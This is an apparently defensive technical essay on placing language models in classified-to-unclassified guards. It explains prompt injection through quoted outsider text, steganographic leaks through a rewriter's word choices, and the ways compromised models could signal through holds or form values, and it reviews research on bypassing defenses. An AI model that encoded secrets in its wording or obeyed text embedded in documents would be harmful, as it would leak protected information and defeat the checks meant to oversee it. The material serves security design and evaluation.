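A redaction model's performance may also depend on whose judgements it learned from. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) describes earlier research in which a model's performance changed when the training documents came from a different office or reviewer. The paper concerns a part of freedom-of-information law that protects officials' internal deliberations, and identifying such material is closer to a guard's work than finding phone numbers is.

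Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, argue that no specification can define which private information a program should redact from free text. Guard evaluators face the same problem with state secrets. The failures on personal data should concern guard owners more than a success would reassure them, because if redactors can't reliably protect the kind of information developers have studied most, there is little reason to expect them to protect less familiar kinds.

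### What a rewriter can add

A model that rewrites text has all the problems of one that only redacts spans, plus additional problems that arise because it produces text that nobody on the high side wrote.

**Invented facts** are the easiest to measure. Jeon and colleagues checked 4,460 statements in GPT-4.1's rewrites and found that the originals didn't support 150 of them, or 3.36%. Some inventions may be harmless, such as a new name for a person whose identity the model was hiding. But at that rate, a rewritten report with 30 statements would contain about one invention. A wrong date for the reopening of the north channel might lead someone to sail into a closed area.

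Weak models can make much worse mistakes. Kuo and colleagues also tested Gemma-7B, another small model, which added an injury and a doctor's appointment that weren't in the records. They found no such additions in GPT-4's output.

Deleting text can also mislead readers. If a tool removes "until the end of April" because the date hints at a repair, the relief agency will think the channel is closed indefinitely. Deleting whole sentences reduces this risk but loses more information.

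**A reworded secret** is harder to detect. A developer might ask a rewriter to remove the secret and otherwise keep the meaning, but sometimes the secret is most of the meaning. In an experiment in *Beyond PII* (2025), people reworded comments to stop a model from inferring private facts. In general, the successful rewrites changed the meaning more than the failed ones, although some people removed the risk with little change. A high similarity score therefore can't show whether a rewrite is safe, because the model may have kept the useful content, the secret, or both.

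**Material from the model's training data** can also enter the new text. Models memorise parts of this data and sometimes reproduce them, and Krčo and colleagues say that nobody can currently guarantee that a model won't do this with sensitive text. Suppose an agency trains its rewriter on thousands of secret reports, one of which describes a minefield near another harbour. When the model writes about the closed channel at Port Callan, it might add a detail about mines. A check only for secrets from the Port Callan report would miss this detail, because that report never mentioned mines.

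A model can also leak text from documents in its instructions. Kuo and colleagues improved some models considerably by showing them up to ten worked examples. At a guard, the most realistic examples would be real secret paragraphs and their approved redactions, and the rewriter could copy secrets from them into its output. Invented examples would avoid that leak, but they might teach the model less.

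A span redactor can be trained on the same secret reports without adding their contents to the released text, as long as code copies that text from the original. For example, it can't insert a sentence about a minefield into a report that doesn't mention one. The model itself remains classified, because its training could still influence which passages it marks.

### Eighty bits in a clean report

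Because the rewriter is free to choose its words, it could also use them to pass on secrets it has read if an attacker has compromised it. The attacker might have altered the model before delivery, put malicious software on its computer, or steered it with text in the document.

Suppose a report has 40 places where the rewriter can choose between four wordings, all of them true, natural and permitted. The number of possible reports is

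4⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴

The choice of one of these reports can carry 80 bits of information, the equivalent of ten typed characters. A position anywhere on Earth can be given to within about a metre in 49 bits, and the minute within a year in another 20, so a single report could reveal where and when a ship will arrive. At 100 reports a day, the channel could carry about 1,000 characters.

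This is the maximum for 40 such choices, and a careful attacker would probably use less. If a normal rewriter picks one wording 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time, a compromised one would have to match those proportions to pass a statistical check. Each choice could then carry about 1.36 bits on average, for a total of about 54 bits, which would still be enough to encode the position.

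Inspecting the report for sensitive content would not reveal the message. Every sentence is true and permitted, so a perfect classifier or an expert reader would correctly pass it. An honest rewriter also has to choose between the wordings, and it might produce the same report by chance. The calculation doesn't show that any existing model leaks this way, and the attacker would need an accomplice who knew how to read the message. But the guard's owners can't rule out such a leak by looking at the output. They would need high assurance in the rewriter itself, which nobody knows how to provide for a language model.

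A deletion tool can also carry a hidden message. If it is free to keep or delete each of 40 sentences, its choices can encode 40 bits, and far more if it can delete single words. Policy removes much of this freedom. The Port Callan report has five sentences, so deleting whole sentences could produce 2⁵ = 32 versions. Three of the sentences are classified and must be deleted, which leaves four permitted versions, or 2 bits.

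Needless deletions are also visible. A short program can list every deletion with the rule that supposedly requires it, and a reviewer can question why the sentence about the ferries is missing. A reviewer could not usefully question a rewriter's choice of "is open again" over "has reopened".

The program can confirm that the remaining text in the report matches the original character for character and in the same order. It can also use the same fixed mark for every gap, because other marks can leak information. The labels some redaction tools insert, such as [PERSON] or [LOC], reveal what kind of information is missing, and a black bar as long as the removed text narrows down the possible words.

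Engineers could prove that such a program works, much as they can for the tug filter. The proof would show that the tool added nothing to the report, but not that it deleted enough. The version that still mentions "a source in the harbour master's office" would pass all these checks.

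## Can text inside a document make the model release it?

Text inside a document can change a language model's verdict on it, because the model reads its instructions and the document as one text. If the guard releases whatever the model approves, anyone who can get words into a high-side document may be able to get that document released. Developers can make this harder but can't reliably prevent it. The most awkward case is a secret report that quotes an outsider, because the outsider's words get into the report without the outsider having access to the high side.

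### How a document steers its own inspection

Suppose a guard asks a generative model whether a text about Port Callan may go to the relief agency. Ordinary software joins the agency's instructions, the relevant pages of the classification guide and the document into one sequence of tokens. Under the instructions, the model should answer "pass" if the guide allows the text on an unclassified network and "hold" if it doesn't. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token. If "hold" gets 98% and "pass" gets 2%, the guard holds the item.

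Every token in the sequence can affect those two numbers. The filter depends on this, because a sentence about broken sensors should make "hold" more probable. But the model also learned in training to follow requests, and nothing in the calculation reliably separates the agency's requests from those in the document. A passage that reads like an instruction, a ruling from a senior official or the end of a completed review might raise the probability of "pass" to 90%, even though the sentence about the sensors is still there, unchanged, on the line above. The guard's software receives the word "pass" with no indication of what produced it.

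To get a secret past a word list, somebody has to reword it. The friendly line about ships that nothing can hear did this by avoiding every listed word. A successful injection instead changes the standard that the model applies, so the secret can stay in plain words, with names and dates.

Websites once had a similar problem with databases. A site that looks up customers might paste whatever a visitor types into a command written in SQL, a database language. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can then make the database run their own command. Programmers call this SQL injection and prevent it with parameterised queries. The site sends the database a command with a gap in it and sends the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command.

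In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, in which David C, one of its technical directors, argued that prompt injection may never be fixed the way SQL injection was. A database handles commands and values differently, so programmers could enforce a boundary between them. A language model has no such boundary, because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Developers can put tags around the document, train the model to prefer the agency's instructions, or look for suspicious passages. In his view, all of these try to impose a distinction between instructions and data that the technology doesn't make.

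In one of David C's examples, a recruiter asks a model to score job applications, and a candidate hides text in a CV that tells the model to approve it. This is close to a guard's situation, because the model is judging a document whose author wants a particular verdict. The recruiter can still catch the mistake at the interview, but a guard's owners can't recall a released report. David C advises that a language model may not be a good choice for a system whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk.

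### The guard as a confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked by someone without its special privileges into using them on that person's behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

In a guard, the privilege is the right to write to the low side. The officer's computer doesn't have it, but the guard's downgrade program does. If the model's answer controls that program, the wording of a document can cause a write to the low side that its author has no right to make, and the inspection step becomes a way to downgrade documents. The attacker doesn't have to break the operating system or forge a signature. The signature is valid, the label check passes if the document is marked UNCLASSIFIED, and the audit record shows that the content filter approved the item.

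Programmers can often fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it act with the requester's rights instead of its own. David C reports a similar rule for language models, from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. An officer has no right to write directly to the relief agency's network, and neither does a journalist whose article the officer quotes. By this rule, a model that has read either person's words should have no power to release anything. This excludes any design in which the model decides what to release, but allows designs in which a model reads but cannot authorise.

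Hostile text in a document could also lead a model that only redacts to leave a sensitive passage unmarked. Code would then copy that passage into the released version.

### Who could put the text there

An insider who writes a document can include text telling the model to release it. Existing systems already rely on users to label each file honestly and correctly, according to the University of Oslo's (2017) announcement of a doctoral defence on data leaks between military networks. Insiders can also already leak a few words at a time in coded messages. Injected instructions mainly let them leak more at once, because a misled model might pass a complete report with its annexes. The insider risks being caught, since the guard keeps a record and a passage addressed to the filter would be hard to explain. They would therefore want to hide the passage where human readers don't look. Rebuilding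 the file removes some of these hiding places but keeps the document's text.

Malicious software on the high side can add a passage to an honest officer's draft between the officer's last reading and signing, so the signature covers text the officer never saw. The software can also choose which secret to leak by copying a paragraph from another file into the outgoing one. It can work at machine speed, and if the guard reports its verdicts to the sender, the software can learn from every held item which attempts fail.

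An outsider can get text into the model's input without an account or a program on the secret network. Intelligence reports often include text from intercepted messages, seized papers, newspapers and social media. Suppose the officer at Port Callan adds a paragraph that quotes a public notice from the harbour master's website, so that readers can compare it with what COPPER WREN says. The notice's author has never seen the report and doesn't know that COPPER WREN exists, but the quoted text is now in the same input as the secret and can affect what a model does with the secret.

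For this attack to work, an analyst must quote the text more or less word for word, since a translation or summary may spoil its effect. The analyst's report must reach a guard that uses a model, and the attacker must be able to read the low side. An ordinary label check also blocks the simplest route, because it stops a document labelled SECRET from reaching the content filter on its way to an unclassified network.

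But two routes remain. First, the hurried officer may paste the notice and the sensor paragraph together into a document labelled UNCLASSIFIED. The model was there to catch this mistake, and the notice could stop it from doing so. Second, a redacting model receives the full secret report because its job is to produce a version for the relief agency. This route doesn't require a mistake by anyone on the high side, because quoting the harbour master's notice is good intelligence work.

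### What robust declassification requires

Computer scientists were studying how attackers exploit deliberate releases of information long before guards used language models. They started from noninterference, the condition that secret inputs must not affect public outputs. A guard can't satisfy this condition because its purpose is to release some high-side information. *Robust Declassification* (Zdancewic and Myers, 2001) introduced a weaker condition for systems that release information on purpose.

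Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, explain the condition with a very short program:

`if x then y := declassify(z)`

Here z is secret, y is public, and x decides whether the program copies z into y. An attacker who can change x controls whether the program releases anything, and one who can change z, perhaps by copying another secret into it, controls what the program releases. If the attacker can change neither, the release is robust. In a guard where a model decides whether to release a document, z is the document and x is the model's verdict. Malicious software on the high side can alter z directly and can influence x through the words it adds. The outsider can influence x without seeing z.

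If a system is robust, an attacker who interferes with it learns no more than one who only watches. An evaluator then only has to check whether the releases are acceptable when nobody interferes, and doesn't have to imagine every possible attack. When a model decides what to release, the evaluator can't take this shortcut, so a good record on ordinary traffic is weak evidence of how the system will handle hostile traffic.

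The condition can also be written as a comparison of four runs of the system, as Cecchetti, Myers and Arden (2017), in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control*, showed. In a simplified form, let s be the secret in the report, let a be the attacker's text, and let out(s, a) be everything that the low side sees. For any two secrets and any two attacks, robustness requires:

If out(s₁, a₁) = out(s₂, a₁), then out(s₁, a₂) = out(s₂, a₂)

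In other words, if one attack doesn't reveal which secret is true, no other attack may reveal it. The next table applies this to the hurried officer's document. The secret is whether the sensors are broken or working, and the two attacks are an innocent port notice and a hostile one.

| Notice quoted in the document | If the sensors are broken | If the sensors work | What the low side learns |
|---|---|---|---|
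| Innocent | The model holds the document | The model holds the document | Nothing |
| Hostile | The guard releases a text that says they are broken | The guard releases a text that says they work | The state of the sensors |

With the innocent notice, an observer on the low side sees the same thing in both cases, so the "if" part of the condition is true. With the hostile notice, the observer sees two different things, so the "then" part is false. One such notice is enough to show that the guard isn't robust, but searching for one and failing to find it doesn't show that the guard is robust.

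*Nonmalleable Progress Leakage (2025)* describes robust declassification as barring an untrusted attacker from influencing the timing or the content of a release. Text that merely persuades the model to send an item to a slow queue would therefore break this condition, although the harm may be small.

Robustness alone doesn't make a system secure. A guard that immediately released every document it received would be perfectly robust, because no attack could change what it did. Myers and colleagues present robustness as only one important part of a release policy.

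### When secret and untrusted text mix

A strict reading of the condition also forbids many useful programs. A password checker reveals a little about the password each time it shows whether a guess is right, and the guess comes from an untrusted user. Myers and colleagues therefore allow a step called endorsement, in which the program explicitly marks a piece of untrusted data to be treated as trusted. The checker endorses the guess, compares it with the password and releases the result.

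Cecchetti and colleagues found that endorsement without limits brings the vulnerability back. Suppose a password checker accepts guesses that carry a "secret" label. Other code that is faulty or malicious can then submit the stored password as the guess, and the checker will admit an attacker who doesn't know the password. Their other example is a sealed-bid auction between Alice and Bob. Bob can't read Alice's bid, but the rules let him submit an expression that means "Alice's bid plus one". The auctioneer endorses it, and Bob wins at the lowest possible price.

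In both cases, the program endorsed something that depended on a secret its supplier couldn't read. Cecchetti and colleagues propose a rule against this, **transparent endorsement**, which lets a program endorse information only if the people who supplied it could have read it. They call this rule combined with robust declassification **nonmalleable information flow**. They prove that in the small programming language they designed to enforce it, a program can neither release nor endorse data that is both secret and untrusted, so it can't get such data out by endorsing it first.

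A model's verdict on a report that quotes an outsider is secret because it depends on the sensor paragraph, and untrusted because it depends on the harbour notice. If the guard acts on the verdict, it breaks robust declassification. If its owners first declare the verdict trustworthy, they break transparent endorsement, because the notice's author couldn't read the sensor paragraph. Under the theory, one of these conditions must be broken as long as the model reads both texts and its answer can cause a release.

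This strict labelling makes sense even for a model that usually ignores hostile text. The proofs work because a compiler can trace which inputs affect which outputs. Nobody can do that through a language model's weights, so the safe assumption is that any input may have affected any answer. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents (2026)* applies a similar rule to AI systems that carry out tasks, treating a model's output as untrusted until trusted code has validated it.

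The auction has a close parallel in redaction. In *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, Kanniwadi and Myers (2026) call Bob's trick "mauling". An attacker mauls by changing untrusted data according to other data that the attacker may be unable to see. They define a program as having nonmalleable information flow if an attacker who can maul is no more powerful than one who can't.

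A rewriting model could encode a secret in its wording on an outsider's behalf. The outsider doesn't know whether the sensors work, but the model has access to that information. Text the outsider puts in the notice might lead the model to phrase a harmless sentence about ferries one way if the sensors work and another way if they don't. The model can do this because every rewriter has some freedom in its choice of words.

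An older example covers malicious software on the high side. Cecchetti and colleagues take it from Wittbold and Johnson. A program picks a random secret bit x and shows it to the high side. The high side sends back a bit y, and the program sends the low side x ⊕ y, which is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. To anyone who doesn't know x, the output looks like a coin toss, so y appears to be safe. But software on the high side that wants to leak some other bit z can send y = z ⊕ x. The low side then receives

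x ⊕ (z ⊕ x) = z

The scrambling is useless because the software read x before it chose y. Similarly, malicious software with a copy of the guard's model can work out how the model will answer before submitting anything.

The theory also shows why a deciding model would make a guard harder to audit. Kanniwadi and Myers give a computer-checked proof that, for programs that pass an automatic check of their labels, it is enough to consider how an attacker can interact with the statements that release or endorse information. An auditor can then concentrate on those few statements. In a guard with a deciding model, one of them would be "release the item if the model answers pass", so the auditor would have to audit the model too.

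The one endorsement still possible is for someone to approve the harbour notice before it enters the report. This would be transparent because the notice's author could read every word of it. But endorsement is only a declaration, and the rules depend on who could have read the text, not on whether it is harmless. A clerk could approve a hostile notice by mistake without breaking them.

### What researchers have found

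The evidence closest to a real guard predates today's large models. Kongsgård, Nordbotten and colleagues (2017), in *Data Leakage Prevention for Secure Cross-Domain Information Exchange*, studied content checkers for guards at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI). They wanted software that would learn from examples which words go with classified content, and found that naive versions of such checkers are vulnerable to manipulation.

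As a remedy, they proposed giving the checker more information than the outgoing document alone. The earlier paper *Data loss prevention based on text classification in controlled environments* (Kongsgård, Nordbotten and colleagues, 2016) described a workspace that records every document a user brings into it. When the user later creates a document there, the checker compares it with the imported ones. If the officer had imported the secret harbour report that morning, a short note about ships that nothing can hear would look more suspicious than it does alone. This improved the detection of secrets that had been summarised, rewritten or pasted into a new document, which are harder to recognise than straight copies. In the 2017 study, they tested the arrangement on a real collection of classified and unclassified documents and found it useful.

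The idea rests on a distinction in FFI's *Information sharing across security domains*, which names content and origin as the two bases for judging whether a label is correct. An attacker who writes the outgoing note controls its content but not the record of what entered the workspace. The record doesn't help if an insider remembers a secret from somewhere else. And if a language model also reads the recorded documents, an outsider's words can reach it through them. A checker that only weighs words doesn't have this second problem.

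A newer experiment shows how much a model's verdict can change without a hostile instruction. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested a different kind of guard, using 19 models that supervise AI agents. An agent is a system that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a bank account. Before each step, the guard reads the user's request and the agent's record so far, then decides whether to block the step.

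The researchers took 1,220 steps with known right answers and translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, which left the right answers unchanged. They also made a control version that changed only the spacing of the request, to see how often each guard's verdict changed even though the request's meaning stayed the same.

Most of the small, open and purpose-built guards changed verdicts more often after translation than in the control. ShieldAgent, a purpose-built guard, changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, compared with 1.6% in the control. Some changes were false alarms, but Nemotron Nano 9B also missed more harmful steps, catching only 54% in English and 7.4 percentage points fewer in Amharic. The effect could also be very uneven. After one request was translated into Turkish, a guard blocked 92% of the associated steps,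 up from 12%. Rewording the requests in English had less effect.

Translation had little effect on the most capable models. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant change in its error rates in the three languages in which the researchers tested it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed none in all five. The researchers also ran Gemini without the user's request, and it gave the same verdict on every step. Translating the request didn't affect Gemini because Gemini didn't need it. A document filter lacks this protection because it has to read the text an attacker controls.

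This evidence about cross-domain guards is indirect, because the models judged an agent's actions rather than the secrecy of documents, and the researchers changed the trusted request rather than the untrusted content. The study used only 58 different requests, and nobody on the team could read Swahili or Amharic. But translation still changed many verdicts, even though it keeps the meaning and isn't an attack. Intelligence reports often quote foreign languages, so an agency would need to test its filter in every language it collects.

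### A model that only returns a score

One defense against prompt injection is to use a classifier that can't generate text. Text inside the document can still affect whether it is released, because the classifier scores the document and that score determines the release.

A very simple classifier shows how this goes wrong. Suppose it gives each word a weight for how strongly it suggests classified content, and scores a document by its average weight. The sensor paragraph has 26 words with a total weight of 13, so its average is 0.5. The guard holds anything above 0.1. Now somebody adds 234 words about ferry times, each with a weight of zero:

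13 ÷ (26 + 234) = 0.05

The document passes with the sensor paragraph intact, even though the added text contains no instructions. Scoring each paragraph separately would stop this trick, but the classifier would then miss sentences that are revealing only in combination.

Modern classifiers don't simply average word weights, so padding may not work on them. But they have other weaknesses, which the fully informed adversary in the Air Force Research Laboratory's 2020 call could search for automatically. In the theory's terms, a score that depends on both the secret and the outsider's words is just as secret and untrusted as a written verdict. Replacing a generative model with a classifier removes only one of the ways to influence the release.

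### Training the model to resist

Developers can also train a model on examples of injection until it learns to ignore them. This helps, but how much is unclear. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that a model trained on known attacks may not resist new ones, even in the same situation. Google's developers responded by training on a much wider range of attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

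How well a lower success rate protects the model depends on the attacker. An insider who tests one wording per second on a copy of the model needs about three hours to find the one in 10,000 that works. If training made successful wordings ten times rarer, the search would take about 28 hours, a delay of only about a day.

Training does more against an outsider who can't practise. Suppose analysts quote 1,000 planted passages over several years, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a release. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If training cuts the chance per passage to 1 in 10,000, the total falls to about 10%. But nobody could guarantee the lower chance per passage in advance, because it would be estimated from attacks that testers had thought of, and the outsider will try to think of others. Outsiders may also be able to practise if the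 guard uses a model that anyone can download.

David C recommends keeping detailed logs, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failures may give them away. Checking a guard's held items for passages addressed to the filter might expose an insider who was experimenting on the guard, but it would not expose one who had experimented at home.

### Word lists fail in ways that engineers can state

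Attackers can evade dirty word lists too. An outsider's words can also affect the result, because the guard holds a report that quotes a notice containing a listed word. A word list isn't robust under the strict four-run condition either.

But the influence runs in only one direction. Suppose a word list holds a document because it contains COPPER WREN. Whatever anyone adds before or after that name, the name is still there, and the guard still holds the document. An engineer can write this as a property:

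If the filter holds document d, it also holds d with any text q added at the beginning or end.

For a short program that searches for fixed phrases, engineers could prove this for every d and every q. They could also state the details that need care, such as text inserted in the middle of a listed phrase or a document that exceeds the size limit. The proof would mean that an outsider whose words end up beside a secret can cause a false hold but never a false release. It would not protect against an insider, who can reword d itself.

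A language model that decides whether to release a document can't offer the same guarantee, because a successful injection is a text q that changes its decision from "hold" to "pass". Searching documents for typical injection phrases before the model reads them doesn't help much either. David C warns against relying on lists of such phrases, since attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways.

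An exact check can be very effective when the defender knows what to look for. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models (2026)* used an automated attacker to test nine defenses meant to stop a model from revealing secrets planted in its input. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that held checked the model's answers in ordinary application code, and it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. However, the testers had planted the secrets, so they knew exactly what to block. A guard can check for COPPER WREN in the same way, but it has no list of all the ways to say that the sensors are broken.

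## Which designs use a model without letting it authorise a release?

Five designs use a language model in or around a guard but leave the release decision to ordinary software or a person. The veto-only model is the clearest case, because a short proof shows that adding one can't make the guard release anything it would have held before. In the other designs, the model influences what authors submit, what a redactor deletes, what a form contains or which rules the guard applies. An attacker who controls the model can exploit that influence, so we judge each design by its worst case, in which the attacker chooses every model output.

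### Advice to the author before submission

An officer at Port Callan writes a draft on the secret network. A model on the same network compares it with the classification guide and shows comments beside the text. The officer edits the draft, signs it and submits it to the guard, which has no connection to the model and inspects drafts exactly as it did before the model was introduced.

At this stage the officer can still correct an honest mistake. A comment such as "paragraph 2 may reveal the state of the sensors" would probably have stopped the hurried officer who pasted the secret paragraph into an unclassified note.

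A compromised adviser can't release anything, but it can change what people submit. It could rate the sensor paragraph as unclassified, or suggest the line about ships that nothing can hear, which contains no listed word. Suppose authors submit 100 forbidden items a day and the word list misses 10. If bad advice steers authors away from listed words and the list then misses 30, the guard releases three times as many secrets with the same filters. The adviser could also hide messages in the wording of its suggestions, as a rewriter could.

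A site can remove much of the model's influence on the officer by letting it return only a paragraph number and the number of a rule in the guide, so that the officer has no suggested wording to copy. The model can still fail to flag a secret, but this does no harm as long as authors remain as careful as they were without it.

The guard holds no extra messages by mistake, but authors get false warnings. The best system in the tests on diplomatic cables wrongly flagged about 11% of the non-sensitive ones. At that rate, an officer who writes ten harmless messages a day would see about one false warning daily. Some officers will learn to ignore the warnings. Others will delete harmless sentences to clear the warnings, and the relief agency will lose content that never reached the guard.

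### A veto-only model beside the existing filters

In this design, an item goes through all the existing filters first. If they pass it, the guard sends it to the model and releases it only if the model also returns "pass". The model can't edit the item or change any other filter.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's X-ARBITOR guard accepts plug-in filters. Its administrators sign a policy that sets the sequence of filters an item must go through, and the guard enforces that sequence cryptographically. A model that can only veto a release could in principle be the last plug-in, though the public fact sheet mentions no language model.

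The proof takes one line. Let F be the set of all items that the existing filters pass, and M the set of all items that the model passes. The old guard released an item if it was in F. The new guard releases it only if it is in both sets, and every item that is in both sets is in F:

F ∩ M ⊆ F, for every possible M

The set of items the guard can release may therefore shrink but can't grow. The proof doesn't depend on any fact about the model, so it holds even if an attacker chose the model. If a prompt injection changes "hold" to "pass", the guard simply handles that item as it did before the model was added.

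Evaluators must still check the code around the model. That code must require approval from both the filters and the model, release exactly the item that the filters checked, and prevent the model from accessing the filters' memory and settings. If the model crashes, the guard may stop all traffic or fall back on the old filters alone, and neither choice releases anything outside F.

A compromised model could still hold every report, or hold only an urgent warning that an ally needs. An outsider who can't get a report released could plant text in a public notice to make the model hold every report that quotes it.

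The model could also send a signal through its choice of which reports to hold. Suppose 100 permitted reports a day reach it, and the low side can tell which ones are missing. If the model holds about 3 in 100, the holds look like ordinary errors, but the pattern can carry up to 19 bits a day. Encoding a position anywhere on Earth takes 49 bits, so sending one would take three days.

Placing the model last limits what it can reveal this way, because it then sees only items that the old guard would have sent to the low side anyway. However, it could still reveal its instructions, the classification guide or anything it memorised in training, all of which may be secret. The proof covers only which items cross, so a site where signals are a concern needs further measures, such as removing serial numbers that expose gaps.

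The main drawback is false holds. With the error rates of the best cable classifier, the guard with 10,000 items would hold about 1,100 permitted ones, and a person would have to review each one. Administrators can raise the model's threshold until their staff can keep up. This loses some of the model's benefit, but the guard keeps all of its old protection because the proof holds at any threshold.

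### How much a second check catches

The proof doesn't show that the model helps. That depends on whether it catches the items that the old filters miss.

Suppose the old filter misses 10% of the items that the guard must hold, and the model misses 5%. If their errors are independent, the share that passes both is

0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%

But both may fail on the same items. A word list misses secrets in unusual wording, and unusual wording may also mislead a model. If the model misses 40% of the items that the filter misses, the share is

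0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, or 4%

That is eight times as many false releases, although neither component's miss rate has changed. The table shows how this can happen with 1,000 forbidden items.

| | If errors are independent | If the model misses 40% of what the filter misses |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold the item | 855 | 890 |
| Only the filter holds it | 45 | 10 |
| Only the model holds it | 95 | 60 |
| Neither holds it | 5 | 40 |

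In both columns the filter misses 100 items and the model misses 50. In the second column, the model does very well on the easy items, which the guard can handle without it. NIST's requirement that redundant filters use different code doesn't prevent this.

An agency should therefore test the model on forbidden items that its present filters let through, because an average over all forbidden items can't show which column applies. With 100 items that the filters missed, it could estimate the 40% to within about ten percentage points. Neither column covers an attacker, who would look for a wording that passes both checks and submit only that.

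### How a site loses the veto property

The property compares the new guard with the old filters, so it holds only while the old filters stay in place. Suppose the word list at Port Callan includes "north channel", which causes false holds. Because a model now reads every item, the administrator removes the phrase. The filters then pass a larger set, F′, and the guard releases F′ ∩ M. This set can contain items outside F, and the model's answer decides whether those items are released.

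Tests on ordinary traffic may not reveal the danger of shortening the list. Suppose the shorter list misses 30% of forbidden items instead of 10%. The old list caught the extra items, and the model misses only 10 of the 900 items of that kind in the second column of the table. About 4.2% of forbidden items would then pass both checks, well below the 10% that passed before the model was added. But if an attacker finds text that makes the model pass anything, the guard releases 30% of forbidden items, three times as many as it did with the old list and no model.

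A site can weaken the other checks without changing the word list. It might admit file types that it used to block, or let more people submit items. It might also have a person read only the items that the model flags, instead of every item. In that case, the model's "pass" replaces a person's approval, so the model authorises releases even though it is still labelled a veto in every diagram.

To keep the model from authorising releases, administrators could judge any change to the other checks as if the model weren't there. They could also leave the old configuration running as a permanent extra condition for release, so the guard never releases an item the old configuration would have held.

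### Deletions that a person approves and code applies

In one design, the guard has to produce a releasable version of a secret report. The model reads the report and returns only the positions of passages to delete. A reviewer sees the full text with those passages marked, corrects the list and approves it. Ordinary code then replaces each listed passage with the same fixed mark and sends the result through the usual filters.

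The approval must apply to exactly the text that crosses. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a way to enforce this for AI agents. When an agent proposes an action, such as emailing an invoice, trusted code records the whole request in a fixed form, including the recipient and the version of the invoice. It then computes a keyed digest, a short value that changes if any part of the request changes, and the system ties its approval to that digest. Only a separate program can send anything. Before sending, it recomputes the digest and rejects the request if the digest doesn't match or the approval is old or reused.

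In a guard, the digest would cover the original report, the list of deletions, the resulting text and the destination. A compromised model then couldn't replace the list after the reviewer had approved it. Ma and Schmid designed their system for use when the software around the model is fully hostile. They also point out that an approved action can still be wrong if the policy is too coarse.

The compromised model can't add a word to the report, but it can leave the sensor sentence unmarked, which the reviewer may then miss. It could also mark dozens of harmless passages to distract the reviewer, or signal a few bits by choosing which permitted sentences to remove.

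Even correct deletions can reveal a secret. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on AI assistants with access to private records. The attacker gave an assistant a page of true and invented entries about a person's health and asked it to delete the wrong ones. The assistant wrote nothing confidential, but the entries it left showed the attacker which ones were true. Against one published defence, the attack revealed 75.6% of the sensitive items.

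At Port Callan, the secret report might quote a newspaper with five guesses about why the north channel is closed. Only the guess about broken sensors is correct, so only that one is classified. A redactor that follows the guide exactly would delete it and leave the other four, and anyone with the newspaper could see which guess is missing. To prevent this, the reviewer would have to delete the whole quotation, including the four guesses that are harmless by themselves.

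This design takes more staff time than the others because a person must read every item in full. The relief agency also loses any information the model or the reviewer removes unnecessarily.

### Extraction into a fixed format

The guard can send a fixed-format message instead of prose. A model reads the secret report and fills in a short form, a deterministic filter checks every field, and code writes a new message from the permitted values. For Port Callan, the message might be `PORT U OPEN CLOSED 30APR`, meaning the quay is open and the north channel is closed until 30 April.

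| Field | Permitted values | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Message type and classification | PORT U | 1 |
| Quay | OPEN, CLOSED or UNKNOWN | 3 |
| North channel | OPEN, CLOSED or UNKNOWN | 3 |
| Channel reopens | One of the next 60 days, or UNKNOWN | 61 |

Only 3 × 3 × 61 = 549 messages can pass. The name COPPER WREN can't cross, and neither can a sentence about ships that nothing can hear. Engineers can prove this for any report and any model, as they can for the tug filter.

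The model can still leak information this way, because it chooses the values after reading the secret. A compromised model could write 29 April if the sensors work and 30 April if they don't. Both dates are permitted, so the filter passes either. With 549 possible messages, each one sent carries at most 9.1 bits, so six would be enough to leak the 49-bit position. The guard could limit how many messages it passes, or accept only a week instead of a day. Nine possible weeks and UNKNOWN would leave 90 possible messages and reduce the limit to about 6.5 bits per message, but the agency would get a less useful date.

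Ordinary software could close the rest of the path only by comparing each value with a trusted source, such as the port authority's calendar. If it could do that for every field, the guard wouldn't need the model.

The values may also be false. An outsider's notice could lead the model to report the channel as open, and a relief ship might then sail into it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes the same weakness in agents that operate a computer. One agent's plan was fixed in advance and included closing any cookie notice, so attackers disguised an advertisement as one. The agent clicked on it without departing from its plan.

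Research on agents supports limiting a model's output to narrow fields. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, rank types of output by how much information they can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries the least, a choice from a fixed list can carry more, and free text has no limit. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) reports that no attacks succeeded in its case studies when models could pass on only data types that can't resemble free text.

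A form with a free-text field offers much less protection. In an experiment in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026), one agent read untrusted text and passed a summary in JSON, a common structured data format, to another agent, which held the dangerous tools. Injected content still reached 63.7% of the summaries, although it no longer caused harmful actions. This was a success for the agents' designers, who were worried about malicious instructions. In a guard, the content itself is the danger, so a free-text field such as "remarks" would give it a way through.

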